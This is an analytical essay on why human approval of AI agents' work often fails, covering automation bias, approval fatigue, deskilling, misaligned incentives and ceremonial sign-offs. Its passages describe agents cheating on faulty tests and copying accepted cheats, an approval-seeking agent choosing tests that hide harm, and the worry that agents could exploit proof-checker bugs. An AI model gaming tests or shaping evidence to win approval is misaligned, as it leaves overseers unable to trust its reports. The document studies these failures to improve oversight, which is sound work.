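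Suppose the agent also proposes large database migrations, of which only 72% are safe, and the engineer approves one only if she is at least 90% sure it is safe. Out of 100 migrations, 20 would break the payment system and eight would corrupt customer records. With no tests she approves none, and with perfect tests she approves the 72 safe ones. An agent whose goal is approvals gets more of them by running tests that cover payments but not customer records. Eighty migrations then pass, of which 72 are safe, so she is exactly 90% sure of each. She approves them all, because Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she approves when indifferent. Eight of the 28 unsafe migrations, about 29%, go live. This happens although the agent reports every result truthfully, and even if she knows which tests it ran.

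The tests leave her no better off than if she had refused every migration, just as the agent's offer of 80 servers left her no better off than the status quo. A threshold of 90% means that an unsafe migration does her nine times as much harm as a safe one does good, so the eight unsafe migrations cancel the benefit of the 72 safe ones. If she could commit to a threshold of 95%, the agent would need tests that let through fewer than four unsafe migrations, and she would be better off than if she refused everything. But she would then have to refuse migrations that are worth approving on the evidence she has.

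This result holds only if the sender knows the receiver's threshold and wants approval above all. The model is not evidence that AI agents are like that. An agent trained on whether people accepted its work could perhaps drift towards such tests without planning to. AI developers have a similar freedom when they choose the tests for safety reports on their own models. The remedy is for someone other than the proposer to choose the tests.

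In the model, each of the 200 routine changes is already 99% likely to be safe, so an engineer with a 90% threshold would sign them without evidence. An agent optimizing only for her approval would therefore have no reason to run an informative test on them.

### How one false pass spreads

The Bayes calculation assumes that 1% of changes are harmful. When agents can see each other's work, a mistaken pass may raise that share. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of which ran on a single model, gpt-5.6-luna. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. An agent could therefore pass only by cheating, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected. Agents were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop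 and explain if they could not complete the task.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' code, which an automatic process marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw cheating that had been marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The label alone had much of this effect. When Vaid simply told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated.

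Withdrawing the confirmation afterwards only partly reversed its effect. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. When an honest teammate warned the others about the faulty test, 82% still cheated if the cheat had been marked as accepted in the record, compared with 20% if it had not been labelled. The habit also carried over to a new problem in the same conversation, where 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. The habit largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

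Vaid also tried an AI reviewer that read the code instead of relying on the tests. It ran on the same model as the agents, yet it approved only one of 172 cheats. A reviewer can therefore catch cheating by agents that share its model, at least when the violation is visible in the code. But rejecting the cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 cheated as well.

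These tasks were unusual because honest work could never pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. For the company, the risk is that one harmful change that passes on Monday becomes the pattern for several on Tuesday, which pass for the same reason.

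### When checking is easier than producing

The AI reviewer's success fits the main argument for letting AI check AI, which is that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Solving a sudoku takes a search, while checking a finished grid takes a minute. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) links this to P versus NP, an open question in computer science. Anyone with a reliable check could find a solution by trying candidates one after another, so producing a solution is harder only because of the search. P versus NP asks whether a clever method can always avoid that search. When a model can only estimate quality rather than check it exactly, picking the candidates it rates highest improves the average result but doesn't guarantee that any particular one is good.

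Models are not always better at checking facts than at producing them, either. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares the advantage in checking to how people recognise a name more easily than they recall it, but cites one test in which a model was no better at checking than at producing, and other work in which checking was worse.

Showing that a change is safe is harder than showing that it is harmful. A single input that makes the change delete customer records is enough to show harm, but showing safety requires ruling out every such input, and a checker that found none may not have looked in the right place. A proof that no such input exists solves this problem, because a simple program can check it line by line, though the proof itself may be very hard to find.

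In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Nobody could have read it all, but the Lean community certified it the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the checks that justified this. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. They worked on an inert copy so that any malicious code in the original could not affect them.

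None of this required trusting Alpöge or the AI. Sutherland (2026) used Claude Code to run the checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, but that matters little because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat them. One independent checker needed less than 28 minutes.

Proof checkers can have faults. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs that year, and that people found a number of bugs in Lean's kernel, the small program that must accept every proof. Some began to worry that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving its theorem, though Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked. People responded partly by using many independent checkers. Breitner also wrote a checker that comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof.

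That leaves the statement being proved as the weak point. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The post also examines 290 mathematical results that OpenAI published with Lean code. In about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed it did, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code might well assume so.

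An organisation can use this kind of check when it can state exactly what must not happen and the relevant facts are inside the system. Lean's website describes how Amazon Web Services applies it to Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. The company's engineers prove security properties of a model of the language, then test whether the production code behaves like the model. The duty engineer could similarly demand a proof that nobody outside the payroll team will be able to read salaries after a change. For other changes, a simple test she can rerun is enough, such as counting the customer records in a copy of the database before and after the change.

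Many decisions can be checked this way only in part, or not at all. In a benefits office, a program can verify that an award follows from the legal formula and the recorded income, but it can't verify that the record is true or that two claimants live as a couple. No one can formally prove that an applicant will do a job well or that a figure on a screen is a combatant, so a confirmation of such decisions remains a judgement.

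Even where a proof is possible, someone other than the agent has to read the statement being proved. An agent that writes the statement itself could prove that a change deletes nothing from the customers table, even though the change empties the orders table.

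## Why do people who are told to check AI stop catching its errors?

Suppose the company gives its duty engineer the log, tests she can rerun, and time to look at them, all of which she has lacked so far. Her approval is then a real check only if she uses them, and still does so on the 170th change of the day. In experiments, people asked to check AI miss most of its errors, including obvious ones. Several mechanisms contribute, and they need different remedies.

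### One planted command

Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask its user for permission before each action by default. In August 2026 the company began replacing those prompts with auto mode, an automated check that lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports, as evidence for the switch, that users approved 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone proves little, since the duty engineer would approve 99% of her changes if she caught every harmful one. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

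People evidently push back on an AI when the question interests them. A plan concerns what the user wants, whereas a permission prompt shows a single command, one of dozens or hundreds, and often arrives while she is busy with something else. The 39% doesn't measure how often users catch errors, though, because a user can reject a safe plan just because she prefers another.

To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic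 also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped only six that auto mode allowed.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding human review to auto mode would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the share stopped by 0.6 percentage points. The testers stopped 13.6% of commands overall, so if the two checks failed independently, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, rather than six. The testers and the software therefore seem to have had some of the same weaknesses.

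The exact figures may not carry over to real work. The testers were not risking their own projects, and a developer may look harder at a command that would delete her own files. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. Anthropic also sells the product and had a new default to justify. Its post does not report how often auto mode blocked harmless commands in the experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. This is more of a reason to be careful with the 89% than to doubt the 13.6%, unless Anthropic happened to choose commands whose danger is easier for software to recognize than for people.

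Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, perhaps based on how risky their work was, and an AI model did the grading. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which is the duty engineer's job. This experiment is therefore not enough to decide whether a company should replace her with an automated check.

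### Long sessions and rare errors

The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. If the duty engineer stopped 17% of the harmful changes among the first 50 changes she reviewed and 5% of those among the other 150, she would stop 8% of the day's harmful changes, or about one every six days. Some of the testers' decline may have occurred because people who click through quickly see more prompts in a session, and so make up more of the later results.

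Psychologists have studied such declines since the 1940s. In one experiment, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour. Mackworth's observers had little to do between signals, but the testers had to answer one prompt after another, so approval fatigue probably contributed too. The company needs to know which problem it has, because shorter shifts help engineers whose attention fades with time on watch, while engineers worn out by requests need fewer requests.

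According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point either bypassed permission prompts or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's user has to get her own work done while guarding against the agent's mistakes, and each prompt interrupts her work to make her check the agent's. They also warn of a feedback loop. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, so an approval that a tired user gives without reading could help teach a later model that the action was fine.

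An alert person is also more likely to miss an error if errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools among other objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

Part of the reason may be that when errors are rare, most suspicions are false. Suppose half of harmful changes and 5% of harmless ones look vaguely wrong to the engineer. If half of all changes were harmful, her unease would be justified about nine times in ten. At the company's actual rate of 1%, it is justified about one time in eleven. She investigates ten harmless changes for every harmful one she finds, and after some weeks she may reasonably conclude that her unease means little. If the agent improves until only one change in a thousand is harmful, her unease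 will be justified about one time in a hundred.

A better agent can therefore make its overseer worse at catching errors, even if no one is careless. Fewer harmful changes may still get through overall. Suppose the improvement cuts harmful changes from two a day to one every five days, and the engineer's detection rate falls from 50% to 10% as a result. The number that get past her still drops from one a day to about one every five or six days. Complacency does the most damage when the remaining errors are much more serious than the ones the agent has stopped making, or when a reliable agent suddenly breaks.

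### An answer already on the screen

An approver who is paying attention may still find it hard to disagree with an answer she has already seen, because judgements stay close to whatever figure or answer came first. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it affects even easy tasks. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants classified patterns by their proportions of dark and light cells. Some had help from a biased AI that misled them about patterns with a 40/60 split. They made more errors on those patterns than participants without the AI, and almost none on the others.

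Professionals also miss AI errors, and experience only partly protects them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 breast scans for suspicion of cancer, with a supposed AI system suggesting a grade for each. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced graded 20% correctly, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%.

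Radiologists may still be better off with AI, despite a result like this. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats simulated reading experiments as a signal that needs further testing. The review also covers a Swedish trial with 105,934 participants in which AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two people, and cut the reading workload by 44%. If an AI is usually right, following it does more good than harm on average, but the radiologist's value as a check depends on catching the cases where it is wrong.

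An obvious remedy is to make people give their own answer before they see the AI's. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 final-year medical students and 30 practising physicians. Each participant listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. During the study, it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten cases, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had broken. Half the participants saw the AI's answer first. The other half answered first and could revise after seeing the AI's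 answer.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every AI recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants caught 58% of the errors there. Guessing between the two possible answers would have caught about half. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned on their own that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

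In the last block, participants who made their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their initial answers were no worse than at the start, so they had given up correct answers after seeing wrong ones from the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that these participants blamed themselves. Their confidence in their initial judgement fell sooner than their trust in the AI, perhaps because they believed the 96% and took each disagreement as a sign of their own error. This explanation is tentative, but most of Anthropic's analysts also gave up their initial position when the agent disagreed.

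Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. The human and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the human alone. In the first block, participants missed the first standard, scoring 81% with an AI that was right 90% of the time. In the other three, they did better than the failing AI but worse than unaided participants. The experiment was small and artificial, with no patient to examine and an AI that declined much faster than most real systems would. It also cannot separate the effects of the mismatched pictures and the AI's errors in the last block. Still, the results count against the assumption that a doctor who has formed her own view will defend it.

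Whether people correct a machine may also depend on which way it errs. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, which they randomly attributed to a colleague or an AI system. They listed which of the five answers were correct, so each teacher could work out the fair mark. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which made the proposed mark three points too harsh. Others saw one with a single correct answer, which made it three points too lenient.

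When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up 1.4 points from the fair mark on average if they thought a colleague had given it, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for subject and county, the AI label increased the error by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. Younger teachers and those with higher degrees or more confidence in technology deferred more to the AI than to a colleague, though the differences between groups are uncertain. Goulas and colleagues think teachers read a strict mark from an AI as a sign of competence, but they asked about competence only after the grading, so this explanation is also tentative.

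The result is partly reassuring for the duty engineer. Her agent's dangerous mistakes are lenient ones, in which it passes a change it should have stopped, and the teachers deferred no more to a lenient AI than to a lenient colleague. But they corrected lenient marks poorly from either source, ending up almost two points from the fair mark. Some of that error may reflect kindness to a weak student rather than anchoring. A benefits office whose software wrongly recommends refusals is closer to the case of harsh marks, which the teachers checked less well when the marks were labelled as coming from an AI.

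### Losing the skill, or never learning it

An engineer who stays alert and independent can still miss an error because she no longer knows enough to recognise it. Bainbridge predicted this for plant operators in 1983, and the most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it afterwards. The researchers told The Hospitalist that every participant had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior".

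Others doubt that AI caused the fall in detection. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) collects the published objections. The patients seen before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is odd if the doctors had lost skill. The Hospitalist also reports a larger fall in centres with higher initial rates. The researchers took this to mean that even highly skilled doctors are vulnerable, but unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average anyway.

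A Norwegian trial designed to look for the effect did not find it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.) The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, and their rate afterwards, 36.3%, was not significantly different from their starting rate.

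This weakens the case for rapid skill loss but doesn't rule it out. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error still allows a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one, although the two studies counted different things. AI had not improved these doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. They had also done only about 180 colonoscopies each with AI. Companies have reason to test their reviewers' unaided skill from time to time, but present evidence gives them no basis for assuming how fast it decays.

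Margondai and colleagues consider aviation the best-established case. Automation leaves pilots' manual flying skills largely intact but erodes their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next, which are the skills an overseer needs most.

Programmers who work with AI may never acquire such skills. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran randomised experiments in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI assistance. Anthropic reports that the AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for the group that coded by hand. The gap was widest on debugging, meaning recognising that code is wrong and working out why. The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the other group in about 25, a difference that was not statistically significant.

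People can also fail to understand work they have just supervised. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Some had an agent that edited their code directly, asked them to accept or reject each edit, and summarised what it had done. Others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent produced more accurate pages faster. But they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code, even though, like the duty engineer, they had to approve every change.

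With the agent, novices submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well. A manager who judges reviewers by the finished product would miss this difference. Students who accepted edits automatically or pasted the task into the prompt also understood less, though weaker students may be more inclined to do either. When everyone then had to extend their page without the agent, the students who had used it did slightly better because they began with better code. After Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the difference in starting code, the students who had used the agent did worse.

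In another experiment, *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI scored 89% on a coding task and those without it scored 69%. Immediately afterwards, 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line from their submission, compared with 85% of the others. An engineer who cannot recall any of the code she approved an hour ago is unlikely to notice that a later change contradicts it.

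None of these experiments followed experienced programmers long enough to see whether they lose skills they once had. Margondai and colleagues describe the evidence for such losses in software as industry data and self-reports, with causal evidence still pending. The self-reports are mixed. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), a survey of practitioners, 64.2% named skill degradation as a problem, and the same share reported significant learning benefits from AI. Calculators offer some reason for optimism, since reviews of dozens of classroom studies found that they improved students' problem-solving. But calculator users still decide what to calculate, and an agent often makes that decision for them.

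*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, observes that two of the main studies came from AI vendors and went against their interests, so commercial bias doesn't explain the worrying results. One is a Microsoft survey of 319 knowledge workers. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own skills kept thinking critically. If that relationship is causal, an agent that makes its overseer doubt herself, as the heart-sound AI apparently did, also makes her check less.

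### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

One counterargument is that experienced users still oversee agents, but in a better way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on records of Claude Code use. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rises to more than 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt Claude more often. They do so in about 9% of turns, or stretches of work between one stop and the next, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed.

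This is plausible, and it resembles what the duty engineer would do if she let routine changes through and spent her time on the rest. A person who watches the direction of the work may notice a mistake that no single command reveals. The agent can also ask for help. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so a person sees some of the hard cases without having to approve everything else.

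The figures are weak evidence about safety, however. A user who approves every action can refuse at the prompt, so she has less need to interrupt. Once she switches the prompts off, she can object only by interrupting, so the interruption rate could rise even if she objects no more often. The Decoder interprets the same data to mean that experienced users grant more freedom but do not intervene much more often. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of these interruptions could have stopped dangerous actions, but Anthropic did not measure what share of dangerous actions users stopped.

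People were also less involved in harder tasks. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that step-by-step approval becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users. Whatever the reason, someone who relies on interrupting the agent has to notice a problem in time to stop it. They can do that if the agent is spending twenty minutes on the wrong approach, but not if it deletes a database in one second.

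## Why do organisations reward signing more than checking?

Tired or overly trusting engineers miss errors they are trying to find. But an engineer may also decide not to look, and that decision can be rational given what she personally stands to gain or lose.

### What a check is worth, and to whom

A check always takes time but only occasionally prevents a loss. Let *p* be the chance that a change is harmful, *d* the detection rate of a careful check, *L* the loss borne by whoever decides whether to check, and *c* the cost of checking. Checking pays when

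*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose the agent tests its own work poorly, so that 0.8% of the changes that reach the duty engineer are harmful. A careful check takes ten minutes, which costs €10 at €60 an hour, and catches 60% of harmful changes. A harmful change costs the company €10,000 on average. The engineer bears only about €200 of that, through an unpleasant meeting and a slightly smaller bonus.

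Each check then saves the company €48 on average, but saves the engineer only €0.96. If the ten minutes are worth €10 to her too, because she falls behind on other work, she skips the check even though the company would benefit from it. She would start checking if she bore about €2,080 of the loss, or if more than 8.3% of changes were harmful. The company benefits from checking once more than 0.17% are harmful, so between those two rates her own interests lead her to skip checks that the company needs.

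Many engineers care about more than their bonus, so the model overstates the problem for conscientious people. It also shows when near-automatic approval is right for the company. If the agent improves until one change in a thousand is harmful, a check saves the company €6 and costs €10, so the company should stop paying for it. That can change if outsiders are harmed too. If customers lose another €40,000 whenever a harmful change goes live, a check saves the company and its customers €30 in total. But the company still pays €10 to save itself €6, so it has the same reason to skip the check that the engineer had before.

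Employers can widen the gap by rewarding speed. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports a survey in which the information company Wolters Kluwer asked 230 US bank professionals which human factor most threatened their AI safety. Automation bias came first with 34%, followed by misaligned incentives with 27%. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at the company, links the two, saying that people with an incentive to speed through a process will probably defer to the AI. However, the survey measured bankers' concerns rather than their reviewers' behaviour.

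### 108 seconds per change

Even an engineer who wants to check every change doesn't have time. If meetings, handovers and breaks take two hours of her shift, she has six hours for 200 changes, or 108 seconds each. At ten minutes per careful check, she can check 36 changes, or 18%. If she picks those at random and signs the other 164 unread, she stops about 11% of harmful changes. Skimming all 200 would do equally well only if she caught 11% of the harmful ones in 108 seconds each. That is possible, since Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw, but most harmful changes get through either way.

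Checking all 200 changes would take 33 hours of work, so the company would need five or six engineers on duty. According to the model, it should hire them, because they would cost €2,000 a day and prevent expected losses of €9,600. But the company brought in the agent to save labour, and its budget would show the extra salaries without any record of the losses they prevent.

Patrick Hall, who teaches at the George Washington University School of Business, gives an example in American Banker of an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes, after which a person spends 11 hours verifying them. The whole process may be slower than doing the job the old way. People who want the agent to look successful have reason to report the three minutes and leave out the 11 hours. Hall also expects companies to keep cutting reviewers, because paying for both agents and people costs more than paying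 for agents alone.

### Who takes the blame

Fear of blame may not correct these incentives, even though the engineer's name is on every approval. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people in her position often get blamed whether or not they had much control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

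One of Elish's cases is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Soon afterwards, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault, but did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Two months later, investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. The car's built-in emergency braking would probably have stopped it in time, but it did not work while Uber's software was driving. Video showed the driver glancing down before the crash, so she may have shared the fault. Elish argues that the focus on her drew attention away from people with at least as much control.

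Even heavy blame can fail to make people check. In the model, blame raises *L*, but *L* counts only in proportion to *d*. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant thought the reactor had too much water and shut off pumps that were cooling it. Their control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so checking the instruments more closely would have helped little. If the duty engineer's screen is so uninformative that *d* is 5%, a ten-minute check is worthwhile for her only if she would bear at least €25,000 of the loss.

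When *d* is 60%, more blame does give her a reason to check, but no extra time to do it. After 36 careful checks, her safest course is to refuse to sign anything else. A company that punishes harmful approvals severely may therefore get a backlog, or an engineer who protects herself some other way.

Agreeing with the machine is one such way. In a study published in *NEJM AI*, researchers led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University used more than 1,300 participants to test how jurors might judge a radiologist who disagrees with AI (Brown University, 2025, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*). The radiologist missed a brain bleed in one invented case and a lung cancer in another. When an AI had flagged the problem and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case (Bettelheim,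 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*). Participants ruled against the radiologist less often when the AI had also missed the problem, or when they learned the AI's error rate.

A follow-up in *Nature Health* used the brain-bleed case again, with 282 participants. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in her duty of care if she read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% if she had also read it before seeing the AI's result. She missed the bleed in both scenarios, so the extra reading did nothing for the patient. Jurors may reasonably see it as a sign of care, and a second reading may catch errors in real practice. But a hospital could conclude that a recorded step protects it in court even when it catches no errors.

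Grayson Baird, a co-author of the follow-up, says radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because a mistaken disagreement "will be used against you". Suppose a doctor faces three times as much blame for wrongly overruling the AI as for wrongly following it. To minimise her expected blame, she should overrule it only when she is more than 75% sure it is wrong. The researchers fear that doctors will order unnecessary scans instead, at the patient's expense.

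These experiments used short written cases, and most real malpractice claims settle out of court. They also concern doctors who dismiss an alarm, whereas the duty engineer's agent mostly reports that all is well, and wrongly rejecting a change causes a delay rather than a death. But agreeing with the agent probably protects her from blame, as it does the doctors. If she approves a change that fails, she can point out that the agent had also rated it safe.

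Contracts can assign blame in advance. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, says in Tanner's *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (2026) that health care providers remain liable in most US states when they use an AI tool. However, the law may be changing. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis told Bettelheim that US judges are coming to hold the developers and operators of AI systems responsible for what the systems do. The American Medical Association wants laws that protect doctors who use the tools as intended.

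Developers can also influence the evidence that courts will later see. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) calls this "algorithmic defensive design", where a developer designs both the medical recommendation and the record on which liability will depend. The duty engineer's approval screen could store her name, the time and a statement that she reviewed the change, but not that she had 108 seconds to do it.

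Such a record can change the company's incentives. Suppose a human signature lets the company shift most of the loss from a harmful change to others, so that it bears €1,000 instead of €10,000. A careful check then saves it €4.80 but costs €10, so the company has good reason to keep the signature but no financial reason to pay for the check.

### Why the ceremony survives

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that a formal procedure can be valuable to an organisation because outsiders expect it, even if it has little to do with daily work. Regulators, customers and investors trust an organisation that has the expected departments, policies and review steps, whether or not these improve its results. Following them to the letter may get in the way of the work, so the organisation keeps the procedure on paper and lets its staff work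 differently, a separation Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Managers assume that reviewers are reviewing, and reviewers assume that someone would tell them if the arrangement were inadequate. Meyer and Rowan noted that decoupled organisations avoid close inspection because it would expose the gap between procedure and practice, and damage the trust that the procedure earns. A manager in the duty engineer's company could propose testing the approval step with a planted harmful change, but would risk learning that the step, which the company has described to its customers as a safeguard, stops one harmful change in nine.

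An auditor might not find the gap either. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors increasingly examined an organisation's systems of control rather than the work itself. They could do this cheaply for almost any activity, and it reassured people who would never see the details. Such an auditor would ask the company whether a named engineer approved each change before release, and would find 200 approvals a day. Power also observed that when audits fail, people tend to demand more auditing. Similarly, after a harmful change, the company might add a second signature, which would give each signer even less reason to examine the changes.

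### An aircraft that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an investigation of the wider causes by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a hot-air duct. Engineers had created the danger in three steps, by fitting the duct in about 1969, adding another hot-air system in about 1979 and installing permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

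The Ministry of Defence's rules required a safety case, which should have caught this. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The Nimrod's took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave found that all three organisations that worked on it had failed.

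BAE Systems, the manufacturer, was supposed to identify and assess the hazards. It left 40% of them "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the duct, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved.

The ministry's Nimrod team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project. The team signed off the work without reading BAE's reports carefully. It then had to rate the remaining hazards itself, and it rated H73 "Tolerable".

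QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. It sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical handover meeting, and later approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. Anyone who saw the approvals would have thought that two organisations had checked the manufacturer's work, when neither had done so properly.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the safety case was signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base knew the aircraft best and had the most to lose, so in the model they had the highest *d* and the highest *L*. Yet they played no part in the safety case and so did not check it, and very few knew that it existed. The people who signed it would not be flying in the aircraft.

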